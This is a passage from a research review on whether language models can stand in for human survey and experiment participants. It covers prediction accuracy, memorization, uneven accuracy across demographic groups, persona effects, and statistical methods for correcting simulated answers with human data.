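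The team had Claude 3 Opus summarize each experiment's design and write two false versions of every conclusion, one reversing the direction and one saying there was no relationship. An OpenAI model then read the design and chose between the real conclusion and the two false ones, 20 times for each conclusion. This method did not simulate individual participants. GPT-4o was right 78 percent of the time when it first reasoned about what might decide the outcome, and 75 percent when it answered directly.

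Guessing at random among the three answers would be right a third of the time. But journals mostly publish experiments that found an effect, so a model could get close to half right by never choosing "no relationship" and guessing between the other two. The 78 percent result is still good, but less impressive than a comparison with one third suggests.

Repeating the question barely helped, because the model's errors were consistent. It was right in nearly all its attempts for 71 percent of the conclusions and wrong in nearly all of them for 18 percent. Its consistent answers were therefore right about 80 percent of the time (71 out of 89), hardly more often than its answers overall, so getting the same answer repeatedly gives a researcher little extra reason to trust it.

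Chen, Hu and Lu conclude that the models have difficulty with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Their regression supports this less clearly, because no subject made a significant difference by itself, though some did in combination with the tone of the conclusion. On ethnicity, the models were more accurate when the conclusion was positive than when it was negative. This resembles the "safe" answers in Cui and colleagues' study, since a model that avoids negative statements about ethnic groups will tend to miss findings of discrimination. On ethical dilemmas, the coefficient has the opposite sign, which implies that the models predicted negative conclusions better, although the article's text describes the reverse.

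For GPT-4o with reasoning, the most accurate method, subject and tone together explained less than 2 percent of the variation in accuracy, an amount that could easily be due to chance. But the regression leaves out 306 conclusions that Claude didn't label because its content filter blocked them. These may well include the most sensitive conclusions, so the regression could understate how much accuracy varies with subject and tone.

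*Simulating Public Opinion* (Miranda and Balbi, 2025) describes a version of this study with 319 experiments, in which accuracy was lower for research on gender and for non-Western settings. In the version with 276 experiments, gender made little difference, and the regression did not include country. So neither weakness is well established for field experiments.

### What leakage may contribute

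All of these experiments came from published articles, so leakage may have inflated the models' accuracy.

Cui and colleagues asked GPT-4 for details of several articles, and it could not supply them. They also argue that its training data typically exclude the full text of subscription journals. But abstracts are free to read and usually state the main finding, so a model could have learned the finding without being able to recall the article's details.

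Leakage could also explain part of the contrast between main effects and interactions, because abstracts and news reports probably mention main effects more often. It is a less plausible explanation for the false positives, because a model that remembered a null result should reproduce it, although abstracts may omit null results.

Chen, Hu and Lu checked for memorization by comparing GPT-4o's accuracy across publication years. The model's training data ended in October 2023, yet it was most accurate on articles from 2024. This is some evidence against memorization, but economists often circulate drafts for years before a journal publishes them, so the model could have been trained on many of the 2024 results. The earlier test on experiments that became public only after GPT-4's training cutoff is stronger evidence that models can predict results they have not seen.

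Cui and colleagues' experiments are also becoming less useful for testing new models. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes a model whose training data include 63 studies from their published dataset.

### Whether newer models do better

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) used an experiment in which 522 Americans rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some also saw a label with an AI system's verdict on each headline. The researchers gave three models the participants' political affiliation and, where available, details such as age and education. The last two rows of the table show how much of the variation in ratings each effect explains, excluding variation due to the other effects.

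| | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 2 (9B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own side's headlines minus the other side's | 0.50 points | 0.43 points | 0.18 points | about 0 |
| Effect of the label | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 16.8% |
| Difference in the label's effect between political groups | 0.2% | negligible | 0.8% | 1.1% |

All three models predicted the direction of the label's effect correctly, but only GPT-5.2 came close on the partisan gap in the first row, reproducing 86 percent of it. This gap is an interaction, because which headlines favour a reader's side depends on the reader's politics. A newer model can therefore predict at least some interactions well, perhaps especially ones as familiar as this.

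GPT-5.2 missed the interaction in the last row, but that interaction is tiny in people, so missing it matters little. Gemma and Llama exaggerated it at least fourfold. Both are much smaller models than GPT-5.2, so the comparison doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 did better because it is newer or larger. The percentages also depend on how much the answers vary. The researchers turned off the randomness in the models' answers, so a similar percentage doesn't guarantee a similar shift in points.

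Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the treatment effects in their three foreign-policy experiments varied with participants' traits. They used GPT-4o, so their results are weak evidence about the newest models. The simulation and the human data agreed in 91 of 108 tests, or 84 percent, but in all 91 they agreed that there was no significant interaction. The human data showed six significant interactions, and the simulation reproduced none of them while producing 11 others. A model that always predicted no significant interaction would have agreed with the human data in 102 tests, or 94 percent.

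The six human interactions that GPT-4o missed may not be real, because 108 tests at the 5 percent level would produce five or six significant results by chance alone. If they aren't real, no model could have predicted them. Neither the 84 percent agreement nor the six misses shows whether GPT-4o can find interactions. A better test would use treatments already known to affect some groups much more than others.

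The personas did help with one main effect. People did not rate a proposal significantly lower because it came from an adversary. GPT-4o did so without a persona, but not with a detailed one.

Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?*, tested whether 12 recent models reproduce the difference between how helpers and the people they help judge gratitude. Forty-eight Chinese students read 24 stories about everyday help, either as the helper or as the person helped. The models responded to the situation about as strongly as the students did, or more so. The difference between a pressing need and one already met was 1.3 points among the students and 1.2 to 1.8 points among the models.

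The models reacted much less than the students to whose side they were on. Students who took the side of the person helped rated that person's gratitude 0.76 points higher than students who took the helper's side. The models' differences ranged from 0.05 to 0.73 points, and 11 of the 12 were clearly smaller than the students'. On average, the models' difference was 0.44 points smaller, and stating the model's role at the start of the prompt raised it by only 0.10 points.

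## Why accuracy is uneven: the cases compared

Tests of simulated participants have produced conflicting results about which groups language models predict worst and whether the simulated gaps between groups are too large or too small.

| Study | People and task | Measure | Predicted worse | Gaps between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Digital twins of 1,784 Americans in 19 studies | Individual accuracy | Less educated, poorer and politically extreme people | Too large on price regulation |
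| Pew Research Center | American adults, opinion polls | Error in each group's answers | Republicans, Black adults | Often too large |
| Verasight | Americans, opinion questions | Error in each party's answers | Every party group, compared with the whole public | Too small |
| Ratto | Americans and Canadians, ten surveys | Distribution of answers in each group | Less educated, poorer, jobless and minority groups | Too small or too large, depending on the topic |
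| da Silva and colleagues | 687 groups in the World Values Survey | Distances between groups | Varied by age and employment, little by sex | Too small in 43 of 52 combinations |
| Li and colleagues | Loneliness by age in four European countries | Group averages | Older adults, for two of three models | Reversed in 6 of 12 combinations |
| Gao and colleagues | Health attitudes in ten countries, no persona | Match between answer distributions | Non-graduates, often people under 50 | Not measured |
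| Powdthavee and Geiger | Guesses about climate support in 125 countries | Error in national averages | Poorer and less connected countries | Between countries, too large for two models and too small for one |
| Ashokkumar and colleagues | Survey experiments on Americans | Correlation of treatment effects | Small differences, in favour of white and Republican samples | Differences in effects hard to predict |
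| Bafna and colleagues | New survey questions in Baltimore | Direction and ranking of gaps | Gap between conservatives and liberals | Too large in three of four comparisons |
| Cui and colleagues | Published psychology and management experiments | Replication of effects | Studies of race | Interactions replicated less often than main effects |

The most consistent result is that models matched less educated people less well. This was true in tests of individuals, groups and models' default answers, so a flaw in one measure is unlikely to explain all three results. However, the difference was only weak in one American comparison.

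The cases conflict on whether models understate or exaggerate the gaps between groups. Default answers usually make groups look too alike, while stereotypes make them look too different. Both errors occur, sometimes in the same model, so no single cause can explain the whole table.

Researchers have tested some of the proposed causes much better than others. Experiments show that changing one detail in a prompt can change what a model assumes about other details, and that personas written by a model shift its answers. Comparisons of models before and after post-training show that it improves some predictions and worsens others. Some experimental evidence supports the idea that models learn about certain groups mainly from what outsiders write. The most common explanation, that models do badly on groups with little text in the training data, is still conjecture. Testing it would require changing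 the amount of text about a group and retraining the model, which none of the studies in the table did.

### What outsiders write about a group

People rarely mention their own race or eyesight when they write online, so a phrase such as "a blind person" appears mostly in texts about blind people, many of them by sighted authors. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) suspected that a persona prompt with such a label makes the model imitate those authors.

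Their study covered 16 identities and 3,200 human participants in the United States. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, while others imitated a group they did not belong to. Four models from 2023 also answered the questions, 100 times per identity. The researchers used six measures, such as shared words and similarity of meaning, to see whether the simulated answers were closer to members' own answers or to outsiders' imitations.

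Four models and six measures give 24 comparisons for a question about what it is like to belong to the group in America, and 48 for two questions about politics. The table shows the number of comparisons in which the model was significantly closer to the outsiders.

| Identity | Life in America | Political opinions |
|---|---|---|
| White people | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| People with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
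| Non-binary people | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

Simulated women and simulated members of Generation Z also resembled the outsiders' imitations in just over half of the comparisons on politics. When asked about immigration while simulating a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

All six measures score the same answers, so 23 out of 24 is weaker evidence than 23 independent tests would be. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic, where identity made little difference to the answers. The effect also doesn't simply follow disadvantage, since white people had the highest count on the first question. Wang and colleagues suggest that it affects groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. White Americans, for example, seldom mention being white. This is plausible, but the researchers did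 not count such mentions in any training data.

They tested the idea in another way, by replacing labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. Authors' names often appear next to what they wrote, so a name should lead the model to draw on text by members of the group. The answers for Black men and women often moved closer to those of real members, though not in every model, and names helped less for white men and women. This is the best evidence for the explanation because the model and the question stayed the same. But a name can also suggest an age, a social class or a region, which could account for the improvement.

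If simulated members of a group answer the way outsiders imagine they would, the group's average is biased only where the outsiders are wrong about the group. This could explain the loneliness study, where GPT-5.6 Terra simulated individual older people as too lonely but estimated the age gap much better when asked for the distribution of scores. To test this, researchers could ask young people to answer as older people would and compare their answers with the model's.

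### Links that the model applies too strictly

Text also contains statements about which traits go together, and a model may apply them more rigidly than people's behaviour warrants. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) studied this in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, using false claims about health, climate change and pandemic politics. They gave several models the profiles of 1,571 participants in two American surveys and one South Korean survey. The models predicted how accurate each participant would find a claim and how willing they would be to share it.

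| | Health | Climate | Pandemic politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between belief and sharing, people | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Correlation between belief and sharing, simulation | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Variation in belief that the profile explains, people | 7% | 10% | 23% |
| Variation in belief that the profile explains, simulation | 83% | 76% | 74% |

People sometimes share a claim because it is funny or shows which side they are on, even if they don't believe it. In the simulation, sharing followed belief far more closely than it did among real people. The profiles also explained several times as much of the variation in belief as they did among real people, so the simulation is likely to exaggerate any difference between groups, such as people who trust science and people who don't.

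Part of this contrast arises because Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of several models before calculating these figures, which removes random variation that the human answers still contain. Suppose a profile explains 40 percent of the variation in each model's answers, and the other 60 percent varies independently across models. Averaging ten models shrinks that 60 to 6, so the profile then explains 40 ÷ 46, or 87 percent, of the variation in the averaged answers.

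Averaging is a less obvious explanation for another result. The profiles described the people with whom each participant discussed such topics. Leaving out this information made predictions of belief and sharing worse in the human data but made almost no difference in the simulated data, because attitudes and habits such as trust in science and social media use dominated the predictions there.

To look for the source, the team examined 42,583 explanations that models had written for their answers. These often mentioned attitudes but seldom mentioned social contacts. The team also searched the open training data of OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and found 187 passages that linked misinformation to traits in the profiles, including trust in science and health literacy.

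The passages show that such links exist in training text, but not that they caused the errors. The search returned at most ten passages per query, and most of the commercial models' training data isn't public. Choi and colleagues call this part exploratory. A proper test would be to train the same model with and without such passages.

### Traits that bring other traits with them

Changing "35 years old" to "65 years old" in a prompt may also lead a model to treat the person as retired, less healthy and living on a different income. Zhang and Ma give this example in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* to illustrate work by George Gui and Olivier Toubia, who varied a price rather than an age.

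In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia had GPT-4o mini fill in the blanks in a description of a shopping trip, at 11 prices from zero to twice the normal price. When the prompt gave a higher price, the model also filled in higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and a competing product, and a later expiry date. These assumptions make sense in ordinary shops, where prices tend to move together. In the experiment, about 1,000 Americans became less willing to buy as prices rose, whereas simulated shoppers were most willing to buy at a mid-range price.

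For age, the consequences depend on what the researcher wants to know. In an invented example, 60 percent of retired people and 40 percent of everyone else want higher pensions, regardless of age. Seventy percent of 66-year-olds are retired, and no 35-year-olds are.

| | 35-year-olds | 66-year-olds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real support | 40 | 54 | 14 |
| Model assumes every 66-year-old is retired | 40 | 60 | 20 |
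| Prompt says that everyone works | 40 | 40 | 0 |

A pollster who wants the real gap between the age groups needs the model to assume that many older people are retired. The second row has an error because the model assumes that all of them are. A researcher who wants to know whether age itself matters needs the last row, and would be wrong to treat either of the other gaps as an effect of age.

Adding detail to the prompt can help, up to a point. In a further test by Gui and Toubia, simulated purchase rates were off by an average of 0.225 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the prompt contained 14 demographic traits. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money reduced the error to 0.097, but with 30 traits the error rose to 0.193.

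The researchers attribute this to the model giving too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. When they fixed the price of a competing drink, simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more and refused it otherwise. Real shoppers would be unlikely to be so consistent. A persona prompt that mentions someone's party could exaggerate partisan differences in the same way.

Telling the model that the price had been drawn at random reduced the error for every GPT model tested, by between 1 and more than 60 percent. This fits the explanation, but the new prompt also told the model to act as an expert on customers rather than as a customer, so either change could have reduced the error.

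### Personas that models write

Some researchers and companies let a model invent the details of each persona. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested how this affects the results. They drew basic profiles for every American state from census data on age, sex and race. Six open models then expanded the profiles, first with facts such as income and occupation, then with subjective details such as politics and leisure, or with a freely written biography. The team produced about a million personas.

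When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the personas and predicted their votes in the 2024 presidential election, the basic profiles came closest to the real result. The more the model wrote, the further the predicted vote moved left, until the Democrats won every state. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections drifted similarly, although the model had almost certainly seen those results in its training data.

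The drift went beyond politics. The more invented details simulated people had, the more often they chose an expensive green car over a cheaper one that was worse for the environment, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. These questions had no human benchmark, so the results don't show how far the answers were from real opinion.

This is good experimental evidence, because each richer persona started from the same kind of census profile. It is less clear which details mattered. The invented biographies were cheerful, used words such as "proud" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship. Li, Chen and colleagues think this tone pushed the answers to the left. A simpler possibility is that the models made too many personas Democrats, since some expanded profiles included party affiliation. The national result would then be wrong even if the model predicted each persona's vote correctly.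 The direction of the bias also depends on the model, since a simulation with Yi-34B, a Chinese model, leaned clearly to the right.

DAPLab's *Digital Twins* (2025), a project summary from Columbia University, attributes the shift to "richer persona descriptions". The experiment supports this only for details that a model invents. Long records of real answers had no obvious drawback of this kind in the study by Peng and colleagues, whose twins ranked people better with the records than without them.

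### Training towards approved answers

A model's second round of training tunes it towards answers that people prefer. Researchers can measure the effect of this tuning by comparing the model before and after it. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) did this for 120 pairs of open models. They used 10,050 decisions that people had made in repeated games, such as bargaining over money or deciding whether to trust a seller. For each pair, they recorded which version's predictions correlated better with these decisions.

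| Task | Untuned version better | Tuned version better |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated games | 213 | 22 |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

People in repeated games take revenge, build reputations and stop trusting opponents who have cheated them. Shapira and colleagues argue that tuning steers a model away from this behaviour and towards what people think one should do.

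The round-by-round results support them. In the first round of bargaining, when there was nothing to retaliate for yet, the tuned version was more accurate in 61 pairs and the untuned one in 32. From the second round on, the untuned version was more accurate in 82 pairs and the tuned one in only 4. If tuning had simply damaged the models, the tuned versions should have done worse from the start. The prompt format doesn't explain the result either, because the untuned versions were still more accurate five times as often when both got the same plain text.

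The games involved no personas, so they show that tuning makes accuracy uneven between tasks, but not whether it does so between groups. *SimBench* by Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026) suggests how tuning could cause both kinds of unevenness. The benchmark combines 20 datasets from surveys and experiments and scores how well a model predicts the distribution of people's answers. In the 13 pairs of models reported in an earlier version of the paper (2025), tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but lowered it where they were most divided. On a yes-or-no question, the point where tuning stopped helping corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24 percent.

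If one group splits 90 to 10 on a question and another splits 55 to 45, tuning would tend to make the simulation of the first group more accurate and that of the second less accurate. This is an inference, because the researchers sorted questions, not groups, by how much people disagreed. They also took the untuned models' answers from word probabilities but asked the tuned models for percentages, so the way of asking could account for some of the difference between them.

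Tuning still did more good than harm on these datasets. In a statistical breakdown by Hu and colleagues, it added 6.5 points, probably by making the models follow instructions better, and removed 1.7 points by making the answers less varied.

Tuning models to give approved answers could also explain why they did badly on experiments about race, as Ning Li suggested. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* reports a result that looks similar. About 45 percent of people typically refuse the vaccine in a scenario where it carries a small risk, but the digital twins of five models refused it between 0.2 and 9.4 percent of the time. Neither study ran the same models without tuning, so this explanation is conjecture in both cases.

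### Knowing more about some outcomes than others

A model can have all the relevant traits of a person in its prompt and still predict some things about them much better than others. To measure this, Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, introduce the equivalent sample size. It is the number of people whose answers a conventional statistical program must learn from before it predicts as well as the language model:

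equivalent sample size = smallest N for which (program's error after N people) ≤ (language model's error).

The economists used the 2021 wave of a long-running American household survey, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics. They gave GPT-4 personas with details such as age, occupation, health, religion and parents' education, and had it predict four outcomes. They then trained two standard programs on larger and larger samples from the survey until the programs matched GPT-4's accuracy. For each program, the last column shows the smallest sample size compatible with the data at 95 percent confidence.

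| Outcome | GPT-4's error | Equivalent sample size, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a home | 24% wrong | 590 and 676 people |
| Drinking alcohol | 40% wrong | 41 and 59 people |
| Hourly wage | 12.50 dollars | 17 and 20 people |
| Smoking | 23% wrong | 1 person |

GPT-4 was wrong about equally often on home ownership and smoking, yet its predictions were as informative as hundreds of people's answers on home ownership and practically none on smoking. This is because even a crude method can predict smoking correctly most of the time. If 13 percent of people smoke, a program that predicts everyone behaves like the one person it has seen will be wrong 2 × 0.13 × 0.87, or 23 percent, of the time. Predicting that nobody smokes would be wrong only 13 percent of the time.

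GPT-4 may have done well on home ownership because it learned from text other than the survey that older, married and better-paid people tend to own homes. It is unlikely to have seen the 2021 survey data itself, which came out in October 2024, after the model's training cutoff of April 2023. Smoking may have fewer obvious links to the traits in the prompt. The measure can't confirm this explanation, because it shows how much a model's knowledge is worth, but not where it came from.

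It also doesn't measure gaps between groups, but researchers could calculate it separately for each group to see in which groups a simulation saves the most interviews.

### Larger and newer models

If a lack of knowledge causes much of the unevenness, larger models should have less of it. Hu and colleagues tested 45 models of very different sizes on *SimBench*. Apart from a small adjustment, the score for a question is

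score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from the human answers ÷ distance of an equal split from the human answers).

If people split 80 to 20 on a yes-or-no question, a prediction of 50 to 50 is off by 30 points. A model that scores 40 is off by 18 points and predicts 62 to 38. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.8, and ten models scored below zero.

Larger models scored higher, but each equal gain required multiplying the size again. Giving models more time to reason made almost no difference. Accuracy still varied widely between tasks. Even some of the best models did worse than assuming an equal split among the possible answers when they predicted how people rate jokes or whom people think a self-driving car should spare.

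The 2025 version compares scores for whole populations with scores for particular groups on the same questions. The table shows how much the scores of five leading models changed when the prompt named a group.

| Trait in the prompt | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Religiosity | −9.9 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −5.0 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Education | −2.6 |
| Age | −1.5 |
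| Gender | −1.2 |

Models may lose more accuracy on religion than on gender because religious and non-religious people probably differ more on these questions than men and women do. Even a model that ignored the trait altogether would lose most where real groups differ most. Giving every group the whole population's answers and scoring that prediction would separate this explanation from the possibility that models simulate men and women better than religious people. Hu and colleagues also chose questions on which groups differ a lot, so the losses are probably smaller on ordinary questions.

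Models with higher overall scores did not lose fewer points when the prompt named a group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 3.1 points and GPT-4.1 lost 3.9, while DeepSeek-V3, which had a lower overall score than either, lost 1.3. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but there is no sign in these results that the unevenness between groups disappears as models improve.

These models all date from early 2025 or before, and results for newer ones are mixed. Zhang and Ma tested whether digital twins reproduce 16 well-known effects from research on biased thinking. DeepSeek V4 Flash, from 2026, reproduced 11 of them, while two older DeepSeek models reproduced 7 each. But Gemma 4, also recent, reproduced only 5, and the two older DeepSeek models had the highest individual accuracy.

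In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, stronger models predicted standardized effects less accurately. Across 15 studies, a fairly small Qwen model was off by 0.80 standard deviations on average, while three leading models were off by 1.25 to 3.90. Much of this gap may come from the leading models' answers varying too little, which inflates standardized effects. In one of the studies, all three gave identical answers within each condition. Newer models could therefore be getting better at predicting averages while scoring worse on this measure.

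*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that two language models running on their providers' servers predicted the direction of gaps between groups correctly in 82.9 and 80.9 percent of cases, compared with 76.8 percent for a statistical model based on demographic traits. The language models are therefore modestly better at predicting which group will score higher, but they could get that right and still predict a gap half or twice the real size. To show that the unevenness is shrinking, researchers would have to put the same questions to several generations of models and report the signed error for each group.

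## Correcting simulated answers with human ones

To calibrate a simulation, researchers ask some real people the same questions and use their answers to estimate and remove the simulation's error. The simulation then adds precision to the human study instead of replacing it, which is why Ludwig and colleagues describe simulated participants as a way to amplify human ones.

Simulated answers have added only modest precision so far. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined data gave unbiased estimates of how various factors affected the decisions, but these were at most as precise as estimates from 11,275 human decisions alone. About 78 simulated decisions added as much information as one human decision.

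### How the correction works

Broska and colleagues used prediction-powered inference, a general method for combining a few reliable measurements with many predictions. It needs a small sample of people who answered the question, the model's predictions for those same people, and its predictions for a much larger sample. For an average, Hullman and colleagues give the estimator as

estimate = human average − λ × (simulated average in the small sample − simulated average in the large sample).

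Suppose 58 percent of 100 people support a policy. The model predicts 66 percent support among these 100 people and 62 percent among 10,000 others. The first term is the human average, 58. It is unbiased but imprecise, because the 100 people may include too many supporters by chance. The part in brackets estimates this sampling error as the difference between the model's two predictions. The model predicts 4 points more support in the small sample, so that sample probably includes too many supporters. With λ at 0.5, the estimate becomes 58 − 0.5 × 4 = 56 percent.

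The model overstates support by about 8 points, but this does no harm, because both simulated averages contain the same error and it cancels.

The number λ determines how much the predictions count. When λ is 0, the estimate is the human average. When it is 1, the estimate is 54 percent, which is the simulated average for the large sample minus the model's error in the small one (62 − 8). Researchers normally choose the λ that makes the estimate most precise. With reasonably large samples, the estimate is then at least as precise as the human average alone.

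The method doesn't assume that the model is accurate, but it does assume that both samples come from the same population or that the researcher has weighted them to match. The model's training data also must not include the human answers from the small sample.

With the best λ, the gain depends on r, the correlation across people between simulated and human answers. If n people answered and the large sample has N simulated participants, then

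effective sample size = n ÷ (1 − r² × N ÷ (n + N)).

By this formula, the result for the moral dilemmas corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Even unlimited simulated decisions would have raised the effective sample only to about 11,400. The next table shows the largest possible gain for other correlations.

| Correlation across people | Largest gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4% |
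| 0.35 | 14% |
| 0.50 | 33% |
| 0.70 | 96% |
| 0.90 | 426% |

The digital twins of Peng and colleagues, with an average correlation of 0.197, would add about 4 percent on a typical outcome.

### One correction for everybody

A correction that fixes the overall average can leave the gap between two groups as wrong as before. In this invented example, renters and homeowners are equally numerous, and the simulation is 5 points too high for renters and 5 points too low for homeowners:

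| | Real support | Simulation | One correction for everybody | A correction for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 60 | 65 | 65 | 60 |
| Homeowners | 40 | 35 | 35 | 40 |
| **Gap** | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 |

The two errors average to zero, so the pooled correction is zero and the gap stays 10 points too large. A pooled correction of any other size would also leave the gap unchanged, because it subtracts the same number from both groups. Estimating the error separately for each group removes it on average, but the correction in any single study will be somewhat off because it is based on a limited number of people.

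That imprecision can be large. Suppose 50 people from each group answer, and the answers have a standard deviation of 50 points, as they do on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. Using only the human answers, the standard error of the gap is

√(50² ÷ 50 + 50² ÷ 50) = 10 points.

If the errors left after the correction have a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error falls to 8. With a 13 percent gain in effective sample size, as in the moral dilemmas, it is 10 ÷ √1.13, or 9.4. (These figures ignore the small amount of noise from the large simulated sample.)

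| | Standard error with 50 people per group | People per group for a standard error of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers only | 10 points | 556 |
| Corrected, 13% gain | 9.4 points | 492 |
| Corrected, errors with a standard deviation of 40 | 8 points | 356 |

With 50 people per group, the human estimate is typically about as far from the truth as the uncorrected simulation, which is off by 10 points. If the simulated gap had been off by only 3 points, leaving it uncorrected would have been better than using any of the three methods. But the researcher couldn't have known that, because even in the best case in the table, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 16 points in each direction, which is too wide to distinguish an error of 3 points from one of 10.

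Correcting simulated answers is harder for small groups, because a group that makes up 5 percent of the population will have only about 50 members in a random sample of 1,000. Researchers can recruit extra members of the group. Design-based supervised learning, a method by Egami and colleagues, allows for this as long as the researcher knows each person's chance of selection and weights the answers accordingly.

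A method by Ludwig and colleagues falls between making one correction for everybody and making a separate one for every group. The researcher uses the human answers to fit a statistical model of the signed error, such as a regression on age, education and party, then subtracts the predicted error from each simulated answer. The correction for a 70-year-old graduate can therefore draw on the answers of other old people and other graduates. But the gap between parties can stay wrong if the regression leaves out party, and a regression with many traits and few people will mostly fit noise.

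### Training the model on the human answers

Researchers can also use their human answers for fine-tuning, which means training the model further on them. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and tested each with and without correction. The study used an American survey of what people had eaten the day before and two questions from Pew's panel, one about living standards and one about the Supreme Court. The simulated answers came from GPT-4o mini and three small open models, and 100 people's answers were available for the correction. The table gives errors as a percentage of the true average.

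| How the team produced the answers | Average error before correction | Average error after correction | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with demographic traits | 56% | 4.3% | 3–6% |
| Prompts with personas based on earlier answers | 51% | 5.4% | 1–14% |
| Fine-tuning on earlier waves of the same survey | 35% | 2.8% | 1–3% |
| Fine-tuning on a separate collection of surveys | 86% | 3.5% | 1–2% |

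The correction made every method usable, but the corrected estimates came mostly from the 100 human answers, because the average λ was between 0.05 and 0.3, depending on the question. When the team fixed λ at 1, the estimates were less precise than those from the human answers alone, as if only 57 to 68 people had answered.

Krsteski and colleagues also tested how a single correction affected different groups. They took a model fine-tuned on the food survey and shifted all its answers by the same amount, so that their average matched the corrected average. The error fell for six of the seven groups they report, including from 13.9 to 8.7 percent for men, but rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent for women. Because the shift was the same for everyone, it cannot have changed the simulated gap between men and women.

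With a budget of 1,000 human answers from the food survey, Krsteski and colleagues got the smallest error when they used 20 percent of the answers for fine-tuning and the rest for correction. Using 80 percent for fine-tuning improved precision the most, but with more bias, and the result was very uncertain. They recommend keeping most of the answers for correction.

The same human answers can't be used both to fine-tune a model and to correct its predictions. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using a South Korean survey from May 2020 in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them false. The team used 74 people as a pilot sample and had models predict the answers of the other 1,392. A model fine-tuned on the pilot answers can memorize them, which leaves its errors on the pilot sample, and therefore the correction based on those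 errors, close to zero. In one version, the simulated ratings of false claims averaged 1.57 on a four-point scale, while the real average was 2.04. Correction raised the simulated average only to 1.58.

Correction moved the estimate of a prompted model that had never seen the pilot answers from 1.77 to 2.12, which is closer to the truth. Another prompted model's estimate was almost exactly right at 2.01, and correction made it less accurate by moving it to 2.12 as well. This is probably because correction brought both estimates near the pilot sample's own average.

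The best fine-tuned model was still more accurate for some groups than others. To measure this, the team calculated how strongly traits such as scepticism and education correlated with people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. They then compared these correlations with those in the simulated answers, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match and falls when the simulated correlations differ in direction or size.

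| Group | Number of people | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,392 | 0.85 | 0.76 to 0.89 |
| Liberals | 365 | 0.73 | 0.46 to 0.85 |
| Independents | 812 | 0.86 | 0.74 to 0.91 |
| Conservatives | 215 | 0.40 | 0.00 to 0.65 |

If the pilot sample had the same political mix as the rest, it included only about 11 conservatives, so the model had little data about them to learn from. The low score may also partly reflect chance, since correlations among 215 people are imprecise and even a perfect simulation would not match them exactly. Choi and colleagues call the differences suggestive. Still, a researcher who saw only the 0.85 would have had no reason to doubt the simulation of conservatives.

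### Treatment effects

In an experiment, the correction has to cover both conditions, because the model's error may differ between them. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) presents a design for this case. The model predicts the answers of everyone in a randomized experiment, but the researcher collects real answers from only some of them. Van Loon and Kanopka derive several estimators that are unbiased for the average treatment effect even in small samples, whereas the usual guarantee for prediction-powered inference holds only in large samples.

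Their software, *mixedsubjects* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026), offers seven estimators. The simplest ignores the predictions and compares the two human averages. Others adjust how much weight the predictions get, and some do this separately for each condition. Separate weights are useful if the model predicts reactions to the message worse than it predicts ordinary opinions. The software also helps researchers divide a budget between people and predictions.

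An unbiased estimate of the average effect doesn't show whether a message works better for one group than for another. That comparison needs people from both groups in both conditions. With 200 people split evenly among these four combinations, and the same standard deviation of 50 points as before, the standard error is 7.1 points for the overall effect and 14.1 for the difference between the two groups' effects. A correction that leaves errors with a standard deviation of 40 points lowers the second figure to 11.3. Few messages have effects that differ by that much between groups, so a study of this size would rarely detect a real difference, with or without the simulation.

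### When the human sample is unrepresentative

Many researchers recruit students or online volunteers, whose answers can give the wrong correction. Suppose a model is right about graduates but understates support among everyone else by 10 points. Graduates make up 40 percent of the population but 80 percent of the volunteers. The average error is −6 points in the population but only −2 among the volunteers, so a correction based on the volunteers would leave two thirds of the error.

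Weighting the volunteers to match the population's education levels would fix the problem in this example. It would not be enough if non-graduates who volunteer for surveys also differed from those who don't, because the model's error might then differ between them.

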